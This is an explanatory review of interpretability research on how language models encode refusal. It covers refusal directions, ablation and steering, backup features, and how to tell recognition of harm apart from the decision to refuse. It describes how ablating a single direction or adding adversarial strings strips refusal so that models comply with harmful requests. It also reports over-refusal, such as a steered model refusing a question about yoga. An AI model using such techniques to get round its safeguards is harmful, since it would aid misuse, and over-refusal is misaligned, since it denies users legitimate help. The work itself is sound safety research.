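# Internal mechanisms that determine when safety behavior transfers

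## How refusal is trained and how activations are read

Large language models write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies that offer them as chat assistants train them to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. Most of this safety training uses plain text in a few widely spoken languages. Users also write in Hausa or Arabic, paste in encoded text, attach pictures and keep conversations going for hours. When the refusals carry over to these settings, researchers say that the safety behavior transfers. Sometimes it does not, and a model answers a request in one language but refuses it in another.

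Counting refusals can show that safety behavior failed to transfer, but not why. The model may not have processed the request correctly, or it may have represented the request as harmful internally and answered anyway. These failures need different fixes. To distinguish them, researchers in mechanistic interpretability measure activations, the numbers a model computes between the question and the answer.

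### From tokens to an answer

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it weighs that token and the ones before it, and adds in a blend of what they hold. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's numbers separately. Neither part overwrites its input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as a sum:

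$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here h′ is the state after attention has added its output. This running sum is the residual stream, and the list of numbers it holds for one token at one layer is an activation. Because the layers only add to the stream, a researcher can remove one contribution and see what changes later in the model. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

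Chat software wraps each user message in a template that adds a few special tokens to end the user's turn and open the assistant's. Because these closing tokens come after the message, they can draw on the whole request, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three models harmful requests with and without the closing tokens. Removing the tokens lowered the refusal rate from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama-3-Instruct-8B, from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama-2-Chat-7B, and from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2-Instruct-7B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant's opening tokens again partway through an answer and found that harmful and harmless cases were much easier to separate at those tokens than at the ordinary words around them. A researcher who reads activations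 at the wrong token can therefore miss a signal that the model carries.

### How training produces refusals

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. This pretraining gives the model its languages and most of its knowledge, but very little tendency to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared published snapshots of OLMo, an open model, from successive stages of training. The pretrained snapshot rarely refused, while every later one refused nearly all of the harmful prompts selected for the test.

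The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests x with model replies y and adjust the parameters to make each token of the reply more probable, which means minimizing

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a token given the request and the reply so far. If some of the requests are harmful and their replies are refusals, the model learns to imitate those too. It takes few of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5 percent of the examples and the model then gave safe replies to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

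Training a model to refuse harmful requests can easily make it refuse harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes five models trained only on refusals. Three of them refused more than 80 percent of harmless requests within ten training steps, and the other two did within thirty. Adding helpful replies to the training data lowered the rate to between 14 and 23 percent, while the models still refused 90 to 93 percent of harmful requests. Any gain in safety therefore has to be judged alongside over-refusal.

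Preference training teaches a model to favor one of two replies to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to score replies as people would, then tune the assistant toward high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the second model and raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. In safety training, the chosen reply is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes trying refusals written by people, then settling on refusals that the model itself produced under a special system prompt, with the model's usual response as the rejected reply.

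The two methods affect refusal differently. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, SFT improved the wording of refusals. Adding DPO cut refusals of harmless requests to 11 percent while the model still refused every harmful one, but raters scored about 95 percent of the resulting refusals as low in quality. DPO rewards the gap between two replies, and poor Hausa does not narrow that gap. Preference training on general data can also weaken refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one whose pretraining ended on ordinary web text and one whose pretraining ended on safety text. The same DPO training removed more refusal from the web-text version, even though that version had not always started with less refusal.

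There is also evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the token-by-token predictions of Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training. The predictions differed most over those first few tokens. Even models without safety training looked safe when the experimenters supplied the opening words of a refusal, because ordinary text rarely follows "I cannot" with full compliance.

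A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in training and those the model meets later. A model's abilities often survive such a shift because pretraining covers so much text, but refusal is learned from far less. In the data for *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a multilingual project that put unusual effort into safety, harmful prompts supplied 4.2 percent of the signal in supervised fine-tuning. A model may therefore have learned from pretraining to read an encoding or a minor language well enough to give a useful answer, even though its refusal training included nothing similar. *Jailbroken* (2023) named this gap mismatched generalization. If the shift is so large that the model's abilities fail too, its answer is more likely to be useless than dangerous.

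### Four links between a request and a refusal

For a refusal to reach the user, the model must first understand the request, then recognize the harm, decide to refuse, and produce an answer that carries out the decision. "Understand" and "decide" are shorthand for measurable states of the activations and imply nothing about whether the model has a mind.

Two requests from the literature illustrate the chain. One, from Zhao and colleagues, is a harmless question about how to kill the lights in a room. The other, from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), is a request for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin.

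The model first has to understand the request. Attention has to connect "kill" to "lights" so that the activations reflect turning off lights rather than killing someone. In the request for the article, it has to connect the accusation to the person. This is easy here because both requests are short and in English. Attention may fail to make these connections when the request is in a language the model hardly knows or its words are broken into fragments.

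If the model recognizes harmful requests, then by the end of each message its activation for the article request should resemble those for other harmful requests, and its activation for the question about the lights should resemble those for harmless ones. A model that reacted only to the word "kill" would group the question about the lights with the harmful requests.

The decision to refuse forms over the last tokens of the chat template, and it does not always match whether the model's activations mark the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that a model refused some harmless requests whose activations resembled those of other harmless requests, and accepted some harmful requests whose activations resembled those of other harmful ones. Someone who saw only the answers would probably have concluded in both cases that the model had failed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless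 ones.

The model then writes its answer. It ordinarily opens with a refusal for the article and with advice about switches or bulbs for the lights. But the required format may leave no room to refuse, as when the model must reply with the letter of a multiple-choice option, a case examined in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). In models that write out their reasoning before answering, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that refusals depend on that reasoning as well as on the activations.

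A break in understanding or recognition is a representation failure, in which the model's activations do not separate harmful from harmless requests. An action failure occurs when the activations do separate them but the model still does not refuse the harmful ones.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

Most methods treat a property such as harmfulness as a direction in the space of activations, so that moving an activation along the direction increases the property. The simplest way to find the harmfulness direction is to subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts.

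A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", then test it on new prompts. Barez and colleagues recommend linear probes because a more complex probe can compute the property itself from information that the model never combined. They also advise training a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well as the first, the accuracy reflects the power of the classifier and is little evidence about the model.

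Papers usually report probe results as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on where the cutoff is set, so if every score drops in a new language, it may stay high even though a fixed threshold no longer flags any harmful prompts.

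Ablation means removing a component and recording what changes. Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from the activations of 13 chat models, at every layer and every token. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the removal and far fewer afterwards. Llama-3 8B, for example, then complied with a request for an article about the president, writing it in the style of a tabloid.

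Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. Asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B generated a refusal stating that yoga can be dangerous.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without choosing a property in advance. These small networks learn to rebuild activations from a few active features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The reconstruction loses a good deal of information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that when researchers put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, GPT-4's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend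 on the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on pretraining data generally lacked a good feature for refusal, whereas those trained on chats had one.

Circuit tracing is an attempt to work out how a model gets from input to output. One version replaces the MLPs with a more readable approximation made of sparse features, then graphs how strongly each active feature affects later ones for a single prompt. Barez and colleagues caution that the graph may cover only part of the model's computation and needs heavy pruning to be readable.

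### Readable and used

If a probe can detect harm from a model's activations, the activations contain that information, but later layers may never use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that early work largely assumed that models use the information probes find.

The clearest demonstration that the information probes can read may differ from the information a model uses comes from image models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects, using patching, which swaps an activation from one run into another. In the last layer, probes read the count very well from activations at the parts of the image that held the objects, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer although probes found little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split language model activations into sparse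 features and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention, but interventions can also mislead. If ablation changes nothing, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy. If steering works, it may have disturbed several features at once. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats both as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, without claiming that the model ordinarily uses that direction to refuse. None of this matters for an alarm for harmful requests, which only has to read activations, but it matters a great deal for a diagnosis such as "the model recognized the harm and answered anyway", which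 may rest on a probe alone.

Measurements of this kind require access to a model's parameters, and most of the evidence comes from open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion, for example, although Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion. Little public work tests whether the findings hold for the much larger commercial assistants. They may not even hold for the same model after different training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applied three training methods to each of three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. In every model, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the pretrained version's and from those produced by the other two methods.

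## Finding the direction that controls refusal

To compare refusal across languages or formats, researchers usually start by finding a refusal direction in the model's activations. The usual method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who contrasted harmful and harmless prompts, computed a candidate direction at every layer and at several tokens, and kept the candidate that best controlled refusal. Each step involves choices, and a poor choice can yield a direction that separates the prompts well but has little effect on refusal.

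### Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts

Arditi and colleagues drew 128 harmful instructions from three public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as writing a Memorial Day speech or naming two benefits of going to college. They used 32 more of each kind to choose among candidate directions, then tested the chosen direction on 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark and another 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. No instruction appeared in more than one of these sets. They studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the smallest with 1.8 billion parameters.

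For each prompt they recorded the activation at every layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the user's message. If h is the activation for prompt x at token i and layer ℓ, the candidate direction there is the difference of means:

$$r_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_{i,\ell}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_{i,\ell}(x)$$

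Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five closing tokens, which gives 160 candidates.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common on average, such as being English instructions inside a chat template, and leaves their average differences. The harmful prompts here are about break-ins, phishing and computer viruses, while the harmless ones are about grammar and speeches, so the sets differ in topic as well as harm. They also differ in what the model is about to do, since it usually refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones. The difference of means therefore mixes harm, topic and refusal, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't separate them.

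*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* sorted its prompts by whether the model refused them instead of by whether they were harmful. That ties the direction more closely to the model's behavior, but it probably doesn't remove the overlap between refusal and harmfulness, since the prompts a model refuses tend to be the more harmful ones.

### Removing and adding a direction

Ablation and steering both start from the vector r. Dividing r by its length gives the unit direction r̂, which has length 1. Ablation measures how far an activation extends along r̂ and subtracts exactly that much:

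$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$$

Steering adds a multiple α of the original vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction after both attention and the MLP in every layer, so that no later part of the model could reintroduce it. They steered with α = 1 at every token in the layer the direction came from.

Suppose, for example, that an activation held two numbers instead of thousands, and that activations averaged (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference of means is (2, 0), so the unit direction is (1, 0). If a harmful prompt's activation is (2.5, 0.7), its component along that direction is (2.5, 0). Ablation subtracts this component and leaves (0, 0.7).

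Ablation has set this prompt to 0 along the direction, whereas harmless prompts average 1. It would also move a harmless prompt from (1, 1) to (0, 1). Ablation therefore removes a distinction between prompts without making a harmful prompt look like a typical harmless one. It also leaves the second number at 0.7, so if the model stored anything about harm there, later layers could still read it.

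Steering with α = 1 can induce refusal because it moves the harmless mean from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the harmful mean. Steering with α = −1, or subtraction, moves the harmful prompt to (0.5, 0.7), fairly close to the harmless prompts, but it also moves the harmless mean to (−1, 1), where no ordinary prompt lies. Arditi and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama-3 8B. Ablation and subtraction both cut its refusal rate from 95 to 1 percent. The model's loss on its own ordinary answers, which measures how badly it predicts them, rose from 0.195 to only 0.213 under ablation but to 0.441 under subtraction.

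### Choosing among the candidates

Generating full answers for every candidate would take a long time, so Arditi and colleagues used a shortcut. Each model family opens its refusals in a few standard ways, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". They added up the probability P that the model assigns to the first tokens of those phrases and took the log-odds:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

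A score of 0 means even odds. They chose the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average score on the 32 harmful validation prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above 0. Ablating it on harmless prompts had to leave the model's next-token predictions nearly unchanged, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. The candidate also had to come from the first 80 percent of the layers.

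The layer limit excludes the end of the model, where activations are closely tied to the words the model is about to write and ablation might simply block the word "I". The researchers also asked an ablated Llama-3 8B to repeat a sentence declining to give dangerous instructions. It did, so the ablation had not just removed the vocabulary of refusal. The limit still allows very different depths. The chosen layer was number 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and number 62 of 80, just inside the cutoff, in Qwen 72B. Directions from such different depths may reflect different stages of the computation, even though both are called the "refusal direction".

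The token varies too. Nine of the 13 directions came from the last token of the template, while both Llama-3 directions came from the fifth token from the end. A researcher who finds different refusal directions in two models or languages should first check that the directions came from the same layer and token.

The refusal score is crude because it uses only the first token of the response. Llama-3's refusals usually start with "I", but other answers can too. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B began its answer with "I'm happy to help". The token list also covers only English refusals. If the same list were used for answers in Hausa, the score could fall because the model switched languages, even if it refused every request.

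A direction can also meet the conditions without making the model reliably open with a refusal token. Llama-3 70B's direction qualified with an average score of 0.126 after steering, which corresponds to about a 53 percent chance of opening with one. Llama-3 8B's direction scored 7.681, which corresponds to a chance of more than 99.9 percent.

The limit on side effects applies only to the first predicted token on 32 prompts. Qwen 7B's direction passed comfortably, at 0.069, but ablating it lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 48.1 to 41.8 percent. For some models, the limit largely determines whether a direction is found. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that most candidates in many models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, had side effects that were too large. Failure to find a refusal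 direction in such a model may only mean that the difference of means was a poor way to look for one.

### How well one direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues scored the final answers in two ways, because each method misses cases that the other catches. A text search counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answer was unsafe. The text search counted one answer from an ablated Qwen 72B as a refusal because it opened with one, although the model then gave the harmful outline anyway. An ablated Gemma 7B responded to a request for a bomb tutorial with a harmless recipe of household ingredients, which Llama Guard 2 judged safe even though the model had not refused.

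Ablating the direction in Llama-3 8B reduced the share of answers rated safe from 97 to 15 percent, a smaller drop than in the refusal rate. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, as in the yoga example.

Ablating the direction left general abilities mostly intact. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, with Qwen 7B and Yi 34B as the main exceptions. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the ablated version offered possible reasons for a cover-up. The direction evidently affects more than the refusal of dangerous requests. It may also affect how readily a model contradicts a user, though the researchers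 did not test that.

The system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation, revealed a larger gap. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9 percent of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark without a system prompt, but only 22.6 percent with its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70 percent either way, and giving it Llama-2's system prompt made little difference. So written instructions could still make the Llama-2 models answer safely after removing the direction. The instructions either act through some other mechanism or change the answer without producing the usual kind of refusal.

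### Whether there is only one

The title of the 2024 paper says that refusal is mediated by "a single direction". The experiments show that one direction per model is enough to largely control refusal. They don't rule out that other directions would also work, because the selection procedure keeps only one candidate.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other directions by adjusting a random vector, without changing the model, until it met three goals: ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it on harmless prompts left the answers unchanged. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, the trained directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference of means under ablation and better under steering, while lowering TruthfulQA scores about 40 percent less. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example,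 accuracy fell from 70.8 to 63.3 percent with the difference of means but only to 67.9 percent with the trained direction. Part of what the difference of means removes is therefore unrelated to refusal.

They then looked for whole regions of directions that work. Given N perpendicular unit vectors b, a concept cone is the set of all their combinations with weights that are not negative:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

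with the zero vector left out. In the two-number example, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper right quarter of the plane. If it were a refusal cone, then (0.6, 0.8) would control refusal just as (1, 0) does, and so would every other arrow in that quarter.

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, judging each cone by 256 directions sampled from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, results worsened sharply beyond four dimensions. Five dimensions is therefore the size of the largest cone that passed this test, which doesn't establish how many separate refusal mechanisms a model has.

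Perpendicular directions may still be parts of one mechanism. Removing one direction leaves an activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute with the altered activation. When the researchers trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, ablating it also weakened the difference of means in later layers, and ablating the difference of means weakened the trained direction.

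They therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence, which two directions have if ablating either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several independent directions that controlled refusal, each weaker than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together removed more refusal than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions, unlike the differences of means, were not copies of the same thing.

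A direction found by training might be a weak spot in the network that no real prompt affects. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues used a program to search for text that would suppress one of the independent directions. They found some, so text can affect that direction, but text optimized for this purpose is far from ordinary use. They also trained all of their directions toward the same target answers, produced with the difference of means, so they may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of refusal.

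Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that refusal also involves many sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They collected features with directions close to the refusal direction, then discarded those whose removal made little difference to the probability that the answer would begin with "I", leaving 110 features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Ablating these features produced harmful answers to 70 percent of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and 33 percent in Gemma. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features produced none in Llama and five in Gemma.

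Many of the features that mattered were inactive on the prompts in question: 77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating these inactive features still had an effect, although removing a feature that is already at zero should change nothing. Ablating the full set led to harmful answers on about 600 prompts in Llama and about 280 in Gemma, but ablating only the active features led to them on only 372 and 103. The researchers' explanation is that the inactive features are backups that switch on and restore the refusal once the active ones are ablated. In Llama, 74 percent of the backups did switch on when the researchers ablated the active features, nearly all of them at the token that marks the start of the text.

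The evidence that these two models have backups seems good, but the evidence that any particular feature is a backup is weaker. Most of the features had descriptions related to programming or punctuation, and when human annotators assigned features to categories of harm, they matched the labels derived from activations only 13 percent of the time. In a further search for interacting features, Prakash and colleagues listed 1,509 features for Llama in their 2025 preprint but 556 in the published version. They also cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data share only about 30 percent of their features.

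Backup features are compatible with a single refusal direction, because many features can write to the same direction. Ablating that direction at every layer and token removes what all of them write to it, including the backups that switch on late. Removing features one at a time lets the others compensate. The independent directions are harder to reconcile with a single direction, because they keep their strength when the difference-of-means direction is removed. Overall, the evidence is consistent with one direction carrying much of the refusal signal and several weaker ones carrying the rest.

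### What each test supports

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, offers a way to state such conclusions without overreaching. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of claims. An associational claim is that two things occur together. An interventional claim is that changing one thing changes the other, on average over some set of cases. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next. The paper uses refusal as its worked example, and its rules apply to the tests above as follows.

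| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on refused and answered prompts differ along the direction | Refusal is readable at this layer and token | Whether later layers use the direction |
| Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless prompts | Adding it is enough to cause refusal on prompts like these | Whether ordinary refusals depend on it |
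| Ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts | Removing it lowers refusal on prompts like these | Whether other directions also control refusal, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of prompt |
| Changing the activation on one prompt turns the answer into a refusal | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | Whether it would work on any other prompt |

Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Steering supports sufficiency for the prompts they tested. Necessity is harder to establish, since Joshi and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual claim, which requires saying what stays fixed when a component is removed. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the direction ablated, but the ablation also changes how the rest of the model behaves, as the backup features show, so the result does not establish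 what the direction was doing before.

Joshi and colleagues list the 2024 paper among works that describe associational evidence in causal language. That seems unfair to its main results, which come from interventions. Their objection to inferring uniqueness fits the paper better. A successful intervention does not rule out others that would also work, and the concept cones confirm that others exist. In a pilot review of 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported.

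They also warn that if a model represents a concept in a region with several dimensions, two sets of prompts can yield two different directions, each capturing only part of that region. Finding different directions in two languages, or for two kinds of harm, is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Ablating the direction from one setting and measuring refusal in the other is a much better test.

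### One vector with two names

Papers disagree about what to call the difference between last-token activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction. They note that two earlier groups, led by Zheng and by Zou, used similar pairs of prompts and called the result a representation of harmfulness, distinct from refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues use both names for the same vector within a few paragraphs.

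Each name has some justification. Ablation and steering show that the direction controls refusal. But Arditi and colleagues also took the directions from four chat models and measured them in the corresponding pretrained models, which do not refuse. There too, activations aligned with the direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Refusal training apparently used a distinction that already existed in the pretrained models. Arditi and colleagues concede that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something that has no simple name.

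The two directions differ on harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse. When Arditi and colleagues added a nonsense string to harmful prompts, Qwen 1.8B stopped refusing, and its activations' alignment with their direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts. Zou's group had reported that such strings barely changed their representation of harmfulness. These results are consistent if Arditi's direction tracks whether the model is about to refuse and Zou's tracks whether the prompt is harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues drew this distinction and measured harmfulness and refusal at different tokens.

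Researchers should therefore name a vector for the test it passes. A vector is a refusal direction if removing it lowers refusal and adding it causes refusal. It is a harmfulness direction if it tracks whether the model treats a request as harmful, even when the model does not refuse. Showing this requires prompts on which harm and refusal diverge. A vector that has passed neither test is only a difference of means. Suppose a model answers a harmful request in Hausa and its activation scores low on a vector labeled "harmfulness". If the vector is really a refusal direction, the low score only confirms that the model did not refuse. An investigator who concludes that the model failed to recognize the harm has mistaken an action failure for a representation failure.

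## Telling recognition of harm from the decision to refuse

Telling an action failure from a representation failure requires measuring both whether the activations represent a request as harmful and whether the model is about to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues proposed taking the two measurements at different tokens. Their experiments are the main evidence that a model can recognize harm and answer anyway, but the results of several could be explained in other ways.

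### Two tokens and four groups of prompts

The first measurement comes from the last token of the user's message, and the second comes from the last of the template's closing tokens. Both tokens can attend to the whole request.

Removing the closing tokens made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse fewer harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. Zhao and colleagues inferred from this that a refusal may not form until the model has processed those tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, since all three models still refused most of the requests. The truncated format also differs from the one used in training, which could weaken refusal by itself.

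To find out what each token holds, the researchers sorted prompts by harm and by the model's response. At each layer they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts to get one center and those of accepted harmless prompts to get another. They then tested the two kinds of mistake, harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a financial trade. For an activation h at layer ℓ, the cluster score is

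$$s_\ell(h) = \cos(h, \mu_\ell^{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_\ell^{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where μ is a center and cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposites. If an activation has a similarity of 0.8 to the harmful center and 0.6 to the harmless one, it scores 0.2 and falls on the harmful side.

At the last user token, the accepted harmful prompts fell mostly on the harmful side and the refused harmless prompts mostly on the harmless side. At the last closing token the pattern reversed, and prompts grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

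These results are averages, and individual prompts varied widely. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that averages the cluster score over all layers at the last user token and labels a prompt harmful if the result is positive. Of the harmful prompts that each model had accepted, the detector labeled 93.9 percent correctly for Llama 2, but only 59.3 percent for Llama 3 and 54.6 percent for Qwen2. If the score reflects recognition, nearly all of these failures in Llama 2 were action failures, while more than 40 percent in each of the other two models may have been representation failures.

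The choice of prompts also weakens the contrast between the two tokens. In the normal template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers needed a third set, SORRY-Bench, to find enough harmful prompts that the models accepted. For the last user token, they appear to have also counted prompts that a model accepted once the closing tokens were removed, which were easier to find in the first two sets. Those sets also supplied the refused prompts that define the harmful center, so some of the similarity at the last user token may come from shared wording. Testing for this requires separate controls.

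### A question that reverses the meaning of "no"

Clusters show only that activations and labels occur together, so Zhao and colleagues also used steering. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference of means at the last user token and a refusal direction as the difference of means at the last closing token. Adding either direction to the activations on harmless prompts caused refusals. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94 percent and the refusal direction raised it to 100 percent, each at its best layer. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction, which suggests that a harm signal isn't always enough to produce a refusal.

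Both directions can lead to refusal, so the researchers needed a task in which they would lead to different answers. In their reply-inversion test, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the request and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" is usually part of a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless. A harmfulness direction should push the model toward "Certainly", and a refusal direction should push it toward "No".

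| Request | Steering | Usual answer | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly | Certainly |

The table gives the typical results for Qwen2. Llama 3 behaved similarly, although the researchers had to reword the question because models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. The harmfulness direction also made the models refuse ordinary harmless prompts, so its effect can't simply be to push them toward agreeable words.

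The researchers applied the two directions in different places, however. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing ones, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the request. A vector added at the closing tokens acts where the model generates its first word, and the harmfulness direction might have produced "No" there too. The restricted runs are a fairer comparison because they add both vectors to the same tokens. In those runs, the harmfulness direction changed the answer and the refusal direction barely did. This is good evidence that the directions differ, but not that they have opposite effects.

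In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues deliberately created action failures by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, yet the average cluster score of those requests at the last user token hardly changed. The training rewarded compliance, which did not require the models to stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

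### How much the position explains

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But the researchers computed both from much the same contrast, refused harmful prompts against accepted harmless ones, and mainly changed which token they took the activations from. Activations at the end of a sentence and at a fixed template marker differ in many ways, so directions computed at those two places could be nearly perpendicular even if they represented the same property.

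Zhao and colleagues checked the neighboring tokens, from two before the end of the user's message to the end of the template. Both kinds of mistake fell on the expected side in all three models only at the last user token. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from that token also had the strongest effect in the reply-inversion test. These results help in deciding where to measure harm, but they don't separate the effect of position from a difference between concepts.

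In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied four models: OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. In GPT-OSS, the harm direction from the last user token had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the text and 0.977 with one from the same token. The second figure is high because overlapping prompts defined both directions. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from separate analyses, but it suggests that a low similarity can be mostly due to taking the two directions from different positions.

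The same study found that activations vary in few dimensions at the token where a model commits to a reply. At that token, the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations effectively uses, was between 8.6 and 14.7. At the last token of ordinary content, it was between 42 and 97 in the three models that don't reason before replying. Directions from two such different places are unlikely to align, and Reblitz-Richardson treats perpendicular directions as something the architecture favors.

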